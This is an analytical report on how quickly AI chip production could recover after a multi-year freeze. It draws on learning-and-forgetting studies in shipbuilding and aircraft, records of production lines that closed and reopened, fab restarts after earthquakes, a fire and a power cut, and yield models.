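The best argument for a lag equal to the freeze, rather than a fast catch-up, is that the industry was already expanding about as fast as it could. When buyers already want more chips than suppliers can deliver, more demand doesn't necessarily speed up growth. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that the supply of skilled people limits how far manufacturing can grow over the next decade, though they think a significant expansion is plausible. Because of this bottleneck, they consider it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone would let the world's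 AI chips perform more than $10^{36}$ calculations in total by 2034. If the industry lacks trained engineers, a freeze wouldn't relieve the shortage unless companies kept training them.

AI chip sales grew sixfold in 2023, so faster growth isn't impossible. But a boom in one product can draw on factories and staff that had been making others. After a freeze on all advanced chips, AI companies would compete with phone and computer makers that had gone without new chips for just as long.

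Someone who expects a constant lag rather than a lasting delay can argue that a freeze of a few years would leave most of the recipes, tools and people in place. Under the rough forgetting model above, an industry that lost a fifth of its experience would need less than six extra months to regain it. That is short compared with a five-year freeze, and well within the error of any forecast.

The lag could also match the length of the freeze by coincidence. Lost skills might add two years while stored designs and research saved two. A forecast that relies on such a cancellation is much less secure, because a small change in either effect would make the lag longer or shorter than the freeze.

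Even if the lag stays constant, the shortfall shrinks as trend growth slows. At today's growth rate, output with a five-year lag would be about a hundredth of the trend level. If trend growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year by then, output would be a little over an eighth of the trend level. The industry would look much closer to recovery, although it would still reach each level five years late.

### Where the three views part

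The disagreements come down to five questions, and people can answer them differently for different parts of the industry. Someone might expect memory plants to restart easily but doubt that the makers of EUV optics would survive. How much extra money would help depends mainly on the answers to the other four questions. It can speed up the recovery if companies can hire trained people and order working tools, but if those are scarce, it may just raise wages and tool prices.

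| Question | Lasting delay | Lag equal to the freeze | Fast catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much production knowledge survives? | Too little to restart without relearning much of it | Enough to resume near the old yields | Nearly all, with new research added |
| How soon can existing fabs produce again? | Only after long repairs and requalification | Soon enough to add little to the freeze | Within months, followed by rapid expansion |
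| Are the people and suppliers still there? | Many have left or closed, and replacements come one after another | Most remain, but they limit growth as before | Most remain, and companies can quickly add more |
| What happens to the next nodes? | Engineers must first recover the old ones | Development continues from where it stopped | Work done during the freeze lets nodes arrive closer together |
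| Can money speed things up? | Hardly, until skills and suppliers return | It restores the old growth rate but can't beat it | It pushes growth well above the old rate for years |

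## How much production knowledge survives a long stop

A company can lose production know-how when it makes little or nothing, which economists call organisational forgetting. They have measured it since 1990, mostly in shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing, where people do most of the work by hand. Their estimates range from almost total loss within a year to no loss. Depending on which estimate applied to chipmaking, chipmakers would come out of a three-year freeze anywhere from near-beginners to able to resume where they stopped.

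### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright found that the inputs needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Engineers call this an 80 percent learning curve, because 80 percent of the cost remains after each doubling. In its usual form,

$$C = aE^{-b}.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of making one more unit, which researchers often measure in hours of labour. $E$ is experience, the number of units the company has made so far, $a$ is the cost of the first unit, and $b$ sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling $E$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so an 80 percent curve has a $b$ of about 0.32. On that curve the hundredth aircraft takes 23 percent of the labour the first one took.

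Experience never fades in this version. A company that built 200 aircraft, closed for ten years and then reopened would build the next one as cheaply as if it had never stopped. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace the running total with a stock that shrinks a little each month:

$$E_{t+1} = \lambda E_t + q_t.$$

$E_t$ is now the company's experience at the start of month $t$, $q_t$ is the number of units it makes that month, and $\lambda$ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. With a $\lambda$ of 0.96, the company loses 4 percent of its experience each month. If $\lambda$ is below 1 and output is steady at $q$ units a month, experience levels off at $q/(1-\lambda)$, where new production replaces what is lost. For a $\lambda$ of 0.96, that is 25 months' worth of output. If production stops, a fraction $\lambda^n$ of the experience is left after $n$ months.

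Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ while a factory is still running by checking whether recent output predicts today's costs better than older output does. If so, the older experience has lost some of its value, even if the company is still improving overall. But most of the estimates come from busy companies. An idle factory might lose knowledge faster because its staff leave, or more slowly because its managers planned for the stop and kept key people.

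### Wartime ships

The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built during the Second World War. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reviews the research on it. The programme produced 2,708 ships, nearly all of one type. The labour needed per ship fell by 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the idea of organisational forgetting in a 1990 study that used data from 13 of the yards. Bongers reports that they estimated only 3.2 percent of a yard's knowledge at the start of a year would remain at the end, a loss of about a quarter every month. At that rate, a yard that closed for a year would have to relearn almost everything.

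Later work with better records cast doubt on this. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that at Calship, one of the largest yards, much of the apparent learning coincided with new equipment and worse ships. As output per worker rose, so did the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. New equipment can also distort estimates of forgetting. If a yard keeps adding machinery, its latest ships will be cheaper partly because of the machinery. An analyst who looked only at output and labour might credit the saving to recent experience and conclude that older experience had faded.

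Ten years later, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-estimated the forgetting rate from original documents in the US National Archives, which made it possible to account for the mix of ships. The new rates were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

Sources disagree on how much forgetting Thompson found. In the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, the economist César Hidalgo reports Thompson's estimate as a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month. That compounds to between 31 and 52 percent a year, which is still large, though far below 97 percent. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) lists Thompson among the researchers who found little or no forgetting. Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve, which may have given different answers. A monthly loss of zero to 6 percent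 seems the fairest reading.

### An airliner that became harder to build

Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar provides the strongest evidence that forgetting is real. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that swung between 4 and 42 a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) analysed company records of the labour that went into each one. By the 112th aircraft, the hours needed had fallen to about a sixth of those for the first. They then rose to a second peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve can't produce this rise, because it assumes that experience never declines.

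When Benkard allowed for forgetting, the formula fitted both the fall and the rise. Adding one parameter, $\lambda$, removed more than three-quarters of the error left by the ordinary curve. His best estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.96 a month, so about 61 percent of Lockheed's experience would survive a year without production.

Benkard also found much steeper learning than Wright had, with labour falling by about 36 percent for each doubling of retained experience. This fits with rapid forgetting, because a company that forgets quickly must also learn quickly to reach the same costs. Data from military aircraft programmes rarely reveal this combination of fast learning and fast forgetting because output is so steady. Benkard points out that 20 percent learning with no forgetting could fit such data as well as 25 percent learning with 5 percent forgetting.

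The second peak in labour came as Lockheed expanded production again, not at the bottom of the slump. A company often can't rehire the workers it laid off, so it has to train new ones just as it tries to grow. Lockheed's union contract made this worse because it gave senior workers a right to many of the openings, and filling one job could move as many as ten people into work they hadn't been doing. If chipmakers behaved similarly, the loss of efficiency from a freeze would appear during the ramp-up, after governments had allowed production to resume.

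Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski dispute Benkard's explanation, according to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011). Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of a similar airliner, the MD-80, as economists at McDonnell Douglas. The three economists compared costs before and after strikes on the MD-80 and TriStar production lines. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. They then added other disruptions to their model, including parts shortages and airlines' demands for spares from unfinished aircraft. These disruptions explained the MD-80's costs well, and once the model included them, forgetting explained much less of the TriStar's costs.

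The strikes are weaker evidence than they look. At Benkard's rate, a three-month stop would leave 88 percent of the experience and raise the labour needed by only about 8 percent, so a slight increase is roughly what Benkard would predict. The quick return to normal counts against that estimate, but supervisors kept working during the strikes and often replaced the strikers on the line. The evidence on parts shortages is a more serious challenge to the estimate, because it suggests that suppliers caused some of the lost efficiency on the TriStar and that Lockheed's own workers may have forgotten less than 4 percent a month. In a chip freeze, this would shift the problem from fabs to their suppliers but not necessarily make it smaller.

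### A factory that apparently forgot nothing

The factory that Egelman and colleagues studied is closer to chipmaking. It belongs to an American company and makes high-technology hardware components in a developing country. The researchers had about ten years of weekly records and spent 19 days in the plant. They compared weekly output with the number of production workers, allowing for experience, the mix of products and the many versions that customers ordered.

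They estimated $\lambda$ at 1.001 a week, with a standard error of 0.002, so they found no sign of forgetting. Two of the four researchers, Argote and Epple, had also worked on the 1990 study that found extremely rapid forgetting, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups of researchers.

A weekly $\lambda$ of 0.997 lies within two standard errors of the estimate and would mean losing about 14 percent of experience in a year. The data therefore can't exclude a gradual loss of that size, though they rule out anything like the TriStar's 39 percent. The factory also never stopped. Demand was growing, managers could hire as they needed, and older generations of the main product stayed in production alongside newer ones. The result shows that a busy technology factory can keep what it learns, but it is much weaker evidence about a factory that has stood idle for three years.

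### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from changes in what companies were making. If a company switches to a product that is harder to build, its costs rise, and an analyst who treats all its products as identical may mistake this for forgetting. Late in the TriStar programme, Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first of the new aircraft needed about 25 percent more labour. Allowing for this raised the estimated share of experience retained after a year, from 55 to 61 percent. Bongers found a similar effect in fighter aircraft. Costs fell by about 14 percent per doubling for the F-22A and the Super Hornet, but by only about 9 percent for the F-35A, which shares a production line with two other versions.

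A company can lose knowledge because its people leave or because the people who stay get rusty, and most studies can't separate the two. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated them by following individual paramedics on ambulance calls to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. It found that turnover caused about twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. Turnover varies between industries, and ambulance companies struggle to keep their staff, so the proportion may not apply to engineers. But the result suggests that a company could avoid much of the loss by paying people to stay.

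Poor records make both problems worse, according to David and Brachet, because workers who stay have nothing to refresh their memories with and newcomers have nothing to learn from. In their review of earlier research, they also report that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most when a task must follow a fixed sequence. Someone returning to a production line might therefore still do the job correctly, but more slowly.

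These differences make the estimates of the fastest loss the least believable. The 1990 ship study lacked controls that Thompson could later include, and a monthly loss of 25 percent is far above what Benkard found even at a company with constant turnover. If most of the staff leave during a stop, a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month is more plausible. The loss could be smaller if a company kept most of its people and records.

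### A three-year stop, worked through

Suppose a factory on an 80 percent learning curve has produced at a steady rate for many years and then stops completely for 36 months. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, the fraction of experience left is $0.96^{36}$, or 0.23. The cost of a unit at restart, compared with its cost before the stop, is

$$0.23^{-0.32} \approx 1.60.$$

Each unit costs about 60 percent more. If production resumes at its old monthly rate, the factory regains experience but also keeps forgetting, so its costs approach the old level without reaching it. They come within 10 percent of it after about 27 months. The table repeats the calculation for the range that Hidalgo attributes to Thompson, and for no forgetting, which Thompson also considered possible.

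| Loss of experience per month | Left after three years | Rise in unit cost at restart | Rise remaining after a year of production | Production needed to get within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest reading of Thompson) | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |
| 3% (low end of Financial Times range) | 33% | 42% | 22% | 31 months |
| 4% (Benkard) | 23% | 60% | 23% | 27 months |
| 6% (high end of Financial Times range) | 11% | 105% | 19% | 20 months |

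A factory that loses experience faster restarts in a worse position but recovers sooner, because in normal times it relies mainly on recent experience, which it can replace in a shorter period. At the 25 percent monthly loss from the 1990 ship study, almost no experience would survive a three-year stop, yet the factory would be within 10 percent of its old costs after five months at its old output. Reaching that output would be very hard, though, while every unit took many times the usual labour.

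Producing more also speeds up relearning. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a factory that restarted at twice its old output would regain all its former experience in 14 months. A chip industry that expanded rapidly after a freeze would get some of this benefit, although it would also need to train new staff.

The example understates the effect of a stop on the TriStar, because it combines Benkard's forgetting rate with Wright's slower learning rate. With Benkard's steeper learning curve, a three-year stop would multiply the labour needed for each aircraft by about 2.5. For a product with a flatter curve, such as the F-22A, the same loss of experience would increase labour by only about 40 percent.

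For a chipmaker, a rise in unit cost would partly mean fewer working chips from each wafer. If the same fabs needed 60 percent more wafers to make the same number of working chips, their output would fall to 62 percent of its earlier level. The number of AI chips has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, so this drop would initially set the industry back about a year, in addition to the freeze itself. The setback would shrink as yields recovered. The other rates in the table give initial setbacks of up to about 18 months.

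The rough forgetting model introduced with the case for a lasting delay gives a much worse result. With 23 percent of experience left, it would add about three years, because it assumes output falls in proportion to experience. The ship and aircraft studies don't support that assumption. They measured costs, which rise much more slowly than experience falls.

### Lines that closed and reopened

Some factories have stopped for years. In the early 1990s, the US Defense Department expected to close many weapons production lines and wanted to know how easily it could reopen them. The research organisation RAND collected data on 11 aircraft programmes that had restarted after a stop or been seriously considered for a restart, and *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993) reports the results.

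Restarting an aircraft production line was much easier than starting one from nothing. A restarted line delivered its first aircraft about one or two years sooner after contract signing than the original line had. Setting up production again took about 10 percent of the original one-time labour. The first aircraft off the restarted line took about 20 percent of the engineering labour, 40 percent of the tooling labour, and half of the production and quality-control labour of the original first aircraft.

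Drawings and tools can be stored in a warehouse, so the work that depends on them recovers best. Skill at assembly and inspection is held by workers, and much more of it is lost. Restarting at half the labour needed for the first aircraft is still a large setback from where these lines were when they closed. On an 80 percent curve, a factory reaches that level with about its ninth aircraft. By its 200th it needs only about 18 percent, so a line that closed at that point would restart with nearly three times as much production labour per aircraft as before.

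In nearly all the programmes, labour also fell by a smaller percentage with each doubling of output after the restart. The new workforce may have learned badly, but some slowing would be expected if part of the old experience survived. Suppose a restarted line has kept nine aircraft's worth of experience. Its second aircraft doubles the number built since the restart but adds only about a ninth to the line's total experience, so labour can't fall by the full 20 percent. Either way, a planner who assumed that the old learning rate would return might expect costs to fall faster than they would.

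Birkler recommends what the contractors called "smart shutdown". Before closing a line, a company would store the essential tools and documents, film people making and assembling the parts, and interview the most important staff. New workers could train with the recordings years later. This would cost little compared with the original programme, and sometimes less than disposing of the tools under government rules. But contractors have little reason to pay for a restart that may never happen, so the study recommends that the government fund the preparations. Chip companies could make the same preparations before a planned freeze, and perhaps be required to keep the material.

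Very few companies in the sample had prepared this way, which suggests that a well-planned restart could go better than the averages. But the averages may also be too optimistic, because RAND had no data on restarts after the original manufacturer had disappeared, and in every case it could assume that trained or trainable workers were available. Birkler warns that restarting might be less practical if a whole industry declined and its skilled workers scattered. A worldwide freeze on advanced chips would be much closer to that situation than to the pause of a single aircraft line.

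Restarting production of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, proved difficult. Demand jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the US military hadn't placed a large order for nearly two decades. Some electronic parts were no longer sold, so the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to redesign sections of the missile. It also brought back retired employees to teach new workers how to build it. Their help suggests that people can remember a process for many years, but it depended on enough of them being alive and willing to return.

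Chipmakers restarting after a freeze might have a less severe parts problem than the Stinger's. Parts go out of production partly because electronics companies move on to better ones, and a freeze would slow that down. Suppliers could still close for lack of orders, though.

Polaroid's instant film came closer to disappearing. When the last plant, in the Netherlands, was about to close in 2008, the entrepreneur Florian Kaps bought it and kept on a small crew of experienced staff. They had the original equipment, but the new company took years to make high-quality colour film again, Hidalgo writes in the Financial Times. This is a worrying precedent for warm idle, because Kaps had kept both the machines and some of the right people. Hidalgo blames the loss of teams and routines, although losing the chemical suppliers a film plant depends on could have a similar effect.

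### How much of this applies to chips

A fab depends much less on manual skill than a shipyard does. Benkard distinguishes industries where workers get faster by repeating their tasks, such as aircraft and shipbuilding, from industries where engineers study the output and keep making small changes to the process. Semiconductors belong to the second group. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all rely heavily on labour and tend to have high staff turnover. Benkard suspected that forgetting was less important elsewhere but had no data to test this.

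A fab stores the results of much of that learning as machine settings, such as temperature, time and pressure. Nobody has to remember these settings, and they are as good after five years as when they were saved. Aircraft builders can write down the order in which to assemble a door, but not the feel of doing it well. In this respect, chipmaking is more like the engineering work than the assembly work in the restarts RAND studied. About 80 percent of the engineering labour in those restarts was unnecessary the second time.

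A fab's settings don't include the troubleshooting knowledge that produced them. How much knowledge the fab lost during a freeze would therefore depend less on how many workers left than on which ones left, and on whether they had started other careers by the time the freeze ended.

Small mistakes also do far more damage in chipmaking. A shipyard that has lost skill takes longer to build a ship, but the ship usually works. A fault at any of a chip's many process steps may ruin it. If each of a thousand steps became 0.1 percentage points more likely to spoil a chip, only about 37 percent as many chips would work. A small loss of skill that barely slowed an aircraft line could therefore cut a fab's output by more than half, at least until engineers found the faults. This is a good reason to measure how yields change in real fabs instead of borrowing a forgetting rate from Lockheed.

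Ships, missiles and aircraft also stay much the same for years, whereas chipmakers keep moving to new nodes. How much a freeze would hurt the next node depends on how much production experience carries over from the previous one. Egelman and colleagues found that the factory they studied rapidly transferred knowledge from older generations of its main product to newer ones. They also cite Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's research on seven generations of memory chips, in which the transfer was statistically detectable in five cases but large enough to matter in only two.

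If experience carries over between nodes as weakly as it did for memory chips, forgetting how to run 3 nm production at high yields would mainly delay the restart of that production. It would have little direct effect on a later node, because engineers would have to learn most of that node's details from scratch anyway. If experience carries over strongly, as it did at the components factory, the same forgetting would also slow improvement at the later node.

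## How idle fabs restart and how yields recover

Chipmakers have restarted fabs after earthquakes, fires and power cuts, and these restarts are a better guide to a freeze than aircraft production lines are. Recovery took from three days to more than six months, but none of the fabs had stood idle for years. A fab's condition after a long freeze would depend heavily on whether its owner had kept the basic systems running.

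### What happens when a fab stops

A sudden stop ruins the half-finished wafers first. Many steps must start within a set time after the previous one, sometimes only a few hours. For example, air begins to form a thin oxide on a freshly cleaned silicon surface, which can spoil the next layer. In 2018 a fire cut the power to Samsung's plant at Pyeongtaek in South Korea for 30 minutes. The company had to discard every wafer on its lines and lost about 50 billion won ($45 million) of production, according to KED Global. A planned freeze could avoid most of this loss if governments let fabs finish the wafers they had already started.

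The clean room deteriorates next. Fans push air down through ceiling filters day and night and keep the pressure slightly higher than outside so that dust can't get in. Without the fans, particles settle on every surface, and the temperature and humidity begin to vary.

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which has to keep moving because standing water picks up bacteria and traces of material from the pipes. A fab can have more than 40 miles of these pipes, according to Gwern. After a long stop, staff would have to disinfect and flush the whole system until the water tested clean.

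Some of the gases in a fab are poisonous, and others catch fire on contact with air. Before a long shutdown, staff empty the gas lines and fill them with dry nitrogen. If they do this badly, moisture can react with leftover gas and corrode the lines from the inside.

Many of the machines that deposit or etch films work in a vacuum. When air enters a chamber, water vapour sticks to the walls, and technicians need to pump and heat the chamber to remove it. Old deposits can crack and flake as the chamber cools, scattering particles over the next wafers. A vacuum pump that has run for months on dirty gas may seize after shutdown.

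Machines also drift out of adjustment. A lithography machine has to line up each layer with the one below it to within a few nanometres, so a small shift in temperature or position matters. After Taiwan's April 2024 earthquake, industry insiders expected lithography machines to need more time than other equipment, because fabs rely on the suppliers' advanced tools to calibrate them. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* relayed their comments from a Taiwanese newspaper.

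### Warm idle and cold shutdown

In warm idle, the air, water and vacuum systems stay on, and technicians can run a few test wafers every week to catch drift early. The fab still ages, because seals harden and parts makers stop selling old components, but the technicians are there to notice these problems.

Electricity is one of the main costs of maintaining an idle fab. Gwern cites a power demand of 55 to 65 megawatts for one older fab. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a fab that size would spend about $50 million a year on electricity even if it kept drawing full power while idle. A modern fab with EUV machines needs several times as much power, and wages, spare parts and service contracts add to that cost. But a few hundred million dollars a year is still small compared with the roughly $20 billion cost of a new advanced fab.

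In a cold shutdown, the owner saves most of that money but accepts more damage. The extent of the damage depends on how well the fab is prepared. A well-organised team would drain the water, purge the gas lines, clean the chambers and seal the tools under nitrogen. A bankrupt company that dismissed its staff within a week might leave chemicals in the pipes.

A complete restart goes roughly in this order:

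1. Staff restore power, cooling, exhaust fans and gas alarms, and check the building for leaks.
2. They clean the clean room, replace filters if necessary and run the fans until particle counts are low enough.
3. They flush the water, gas and chemical lines and test what comes out.
4. Technicians, often from the toolmakers, replace worn parts, pump down the vacuum chambers and recalibrate the machines.
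5. Engineers run blank wafers through each machine and look for stray particles and uneven films.
6. They run test wafers through the entire process and compare the finished chips with those from before the stop.
7. They stress some of the chips with heat and high voltage to check that they will last, and customers approve the results.
8. The fab starts production wafers in growing numbers, and the first chips for sale come out weeks or months later.

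A fab in warm idle could start with recalibration and might need few new parts. After a cold shutdown, technicians wouldn't know the condition of many tools until they switched them on.

### Restarts after earthquakes, a fire and a power cut

TSMC had the fastest recoveries. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, but the fabs kept their power, and the buildings and EUV machines were undamaged. More than 70 percent of the tools were working again within 10 hours, and all were working by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024).

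An earthquake on 21 January 2025 was weaker than the 2024 earthquake but cost TSMC more. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage but had to scrap wafers, and estimated its losses at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. The 2024 earthquake had cost about NT$3 billion, according to the company's annual report. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* reported at the time that up to 20,000 part-finished wafers might have been affected in 2025. Production still returned to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

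Longer power cuts are much more serious. In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas shut down several chip plants around Austin, including Samsung's (King, 2021, *Texas power failures shut down chip factories*). Samsung knew the cut was coming and had time to prepare, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. Even so, the fab did not return to 90 percent of its production level until 31 March, about six weeks later. Recovery took far longer than the outage itself, according to DCD. The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung 300 to 400 billion won (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*).

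Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars and industry, has had to restart its Naka factory twice. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged the factory, and the company first hoped to resume some production in July. More than 2,000 workers from outside Renesas came to help, and the company brought the date forward to mid-June and then to 1 June. By then it had been running test wafers for more than five weeks, and the chips from them had done as well in quality and reliability tests as those made before the earthquake, according to Renesas (2011).

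Customers had to wait for chips even after wafer production resumed. Evertiq (2011) reported in May that Renesas expected to be starting wafers at its normal rate by the end of July but not to ship the first products until the end of August. Renesas later expected full supply by the end of September, counting chips from its other factories and from outside manufacturers.

On 19 March 2021 a fire burned part of a production line at Renesas' Naka factory. Workers cleaned the line's clean room from under the floor to above the ceiling and replaced the air filters, and the room was running again after three weeks. As many as 1,600 people a day came from toolmakers, materials suppliers, builders and other partner companies, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). The last replacement machine, a wafer polisher, arrived on 27 May, and Renesas had recovered 88 percent of capacity by the end of that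 month. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), production returned to its pre-fire level on 24 June, and the company expected shipments to do the same around the third week of July.

| Event | Restart of production | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, earthquake of April 2024 | Over 70 percent of tools within 10 hours | All tools within 3 days |
| TSMC, earthquake of January 2025 | Within days | Within a few days |
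| Samsung Austin, power and water cut of February 2021 | Within weeks | 90 percent of production after about 6 weeks |
| Renesas Naka, fire of March 2021 | After 29 days | Production after 97 days, shipments expected after about 4 months |
| Renesas Naka, earthquake of March 2011 | After 82 days | Full supply expected after more than 6 months, with outside help |

These stops lasted days to months. The companies still had their staff, and their suppliers were in business and had good reason to hurry, especially during the 2021 chip shortage. These recovery times are therefore close to a minimum for a fab restarting after a freeze of several years.

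They also come from one or a few plants at a time. Toolmakers could send engineers to Naka because most of their other customers were running normally. If every advanced fab in the world restarted in the same month, toolmakers would have to choose which ones to help first. A single fab in warm idle might recover in weeks, as Samsung's did, but the last fab in a worldwide queue could wait much longer.

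### Fabs that stood empty for years

Several companies have left fabs unused for years, mostly before the fabs had made any chips. Intel halted work on Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction, as Gwern recounts. In February 2017 Intel announced that it would spend $7 billion to finish the fab, and it was fully operational in 2020. Intel had a building but still had to install the production tools. Its engineers had developed the process at other sites, so they didn't have to rediscover how to make the chips.

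Texas Instruments did something similar more cheaply. It finished the shell of a fab in Richardson, Texas, in 2006 and left it empty. In 2009 it decided to equip it for analog chips, which process signals such as sound or voltage and don't need the newest nodes. It bought many of the tools second-hand from Qimonda, a bankrupt memory maker, and began production about a year later.

Qimonda's fab near Richmond, Virginia, never reopened. Its tools went to new owners, and the building became a data centre. Siemens closed another memory plant, on Tyneside in England, in 1998 after little more than a year of production. Atmel, an American company, bought that plant in 2000 and made different chips there.

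None of these companies stopped an advanced process for years and then resumed it on the same tools, so the cases are better evidence about rebuilding a fab than about restarting one. An owner with a sound building but no usable tools might need between one year, as in Richardson, and about three and a half, as in Arizona. An advanced fab would probably be nearer the upper figure, because it can't buy many of its tools second-hand. Even that estimate assumes that toolmakers can deliver as usual and that engineers have a working process to copy, which might no longer exist anywhere after a worldwide cold shutdown.

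### How defects reduce output

A fab can have all its machines running again and still produce few working chips. Yield depends on the size of the chip and on *defect density*, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random, the yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

$A$ is the chip's area in square centimetres and $D$ is the defect density, so chips have $AD$ defects on average. The formula gives the share of chips that have none.

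Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a burst of particles hits one part of a wafer and leaves the rest alone. Several defects may land on a chip that one would have ruined anyway. A standard refinement allows for this:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{AD}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

A small $\alpha$ means strong clustering, and values around 2 or 3 are common. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches that of the simple formula.

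Large AI chips are unusually sensitive to defects. The die of Nvidia's H100 covers about 8 square centimetres, compared with roughly 1 for a phone processor. The table shows how the yield of each changes if the defect density triples from 0.1 to 0.3, with $\alpha$ set to 2 in the last column.

| Chip | Defects per cm² | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |
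| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 0.3 | 74% | 76% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 51% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 0.3 | 9% | 21% |

The phone chipmaker loses less than a fifth of its output. The AI chipmaker loses 80 percent if defects are random and about 60 percent if they cluster. A fab that restarted with dirtier tools could therefore supply phone makers quite well while AI companies got very little.

Designers can reduce this problem by including spare blocks. The full H100 design has 144 identical processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the main version with 132 switched on, so a chip with a few faulty blocks is still usable. If this made defects harmless over half the chip, and defects were random, the yield would be 67 percent at the lower defect density and 30 percent at the higher one, so output would fall by 55 percent.

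If defects tripled, AI chip output would initially fall by 55 to 80 percent. At the recent growth rate in the number of AI chips, that would set output back roughly 1.7 to 3.4 years, on top of the freeze, until engineers removed the extra defects.

### How engineers raise yields

Testers record which chips on a wafer fail and how. Engineers then compare the pattern of failures with the list of machines that processed the wafer. A ring of dead chips near the edge may come from uneven etching, while a fault on every second wafer may come from one of two chambers in the same machine. They change something, run more wafers and see whether the fault has gone.

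Raising yields is slow because an advanced wafer takes months to make. If a team waited for finished chips before trying each new change, it could test only about four changes a year. Fabs speed this up by inspecting wafers partway through production and by running some wafers through only the steps being studied.

Engineers also need large numbers of wafers to find rare faults. An advanced process can have many such faults, and together they ruin a lot of chips. Suppose that one kind of fault ruins one large AI chip in 10,000, and that engineers need ten examples to see a pattern. They would need about 100,000 chips, or almost 1,700 wafers at about 60 chips per wafer. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month processes that many in less than two days, but a pilot line that starts 500 a month needs more than three months.

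TSMC says that defect density falls mainly through production volume and product variety, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Different designs stress a process differently and so expose different weaknesses. If a freeze covered only AI chips, a fab that kept making several kinds of phone and laptop chips would keep finding defects that also affect AI chips.

Defect density can fall quickly when a fab has a full flow of wafers. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC's 7 nm node was down to 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after high-volume production began. The 5 nm node stood at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, during its first months of volume production. Cutress describes anything below 0.5 as usually good. That is true for a phone processor, but if defects were randomly distributed at 0.5 per square centimetre, fewer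 than 2 percent of 8 cm² chips would work.

The 7 nm record gives a rough upper limit on how long yields would take to recover at a node a company already knows. TSMC reached 0.09 defects per square centimeter within three quarters on a process that was new to mass production, so an equally capable team should be able to repeat this within about a year, even if it had lost everything it learned from volume production. A severe yield loss would then add years to the lag when production resumed, but much less a year later. This limit would not hold if most of the team had left or if materials from new suppliers behaved differently.

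In a 1994 study of learning across the memory chip industry from 1974 to 1992, the economists Irwin and Klenow estimated that a company's costs fell by an average of 20 percent each time its experience doubled. A company also learned from its rivals' production, but only a third as much per chip as from its own. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

By this estimate, a company with a fifth of world production would get more than half of its learning from these spillovers, because other companies together make four times as many chips. If it restarted alone, it would have to do without that learning. The effect would be much smaller for TSMC, which has few rivals to learn from at the newest nodes.

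More recent work suggests slower learning. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg et al., 2024) builds an economic model of the chip industry. Its preliminary estimates show that companies learn by producing, but less than people commonly believe, and that a lot of knowledge crosses borders. The paper suggests that much of this knowledge travels through deliberate technology transfer and through chip designers that work with several manufacturers.

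If learning matters less than economists used to think, a company has less to relearn after stopping production. But neither study observed companies that had been idle for years, and costs depend on much besides yield. A fab's own defect records would be a better guide to its restart than either industry average.

### Nodes that fabs already know, and nodes they have never ramped

Fabs keep settings and defect records for nodes already in volume production. TSMC's large fabs share standard recipes, tool settings, measurement methods and yield procedures through one central system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. When engineers at one site find the cause of a defect, other sites can adopt the fix. After a freeze, engineers could look up which faults had appeared before and how their predecessors had fixed them.

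TSMC's start of 2 nm production shows how well a process can move to unfamiliar tools. Tom's Hardware reported that the company began at Fab 22 near Kaohsiung, rather than at the fab next to its research centre in another part of Taiwan. However, the engineers who had developed the process were still at work and could help whenever the instructions weren't enough.

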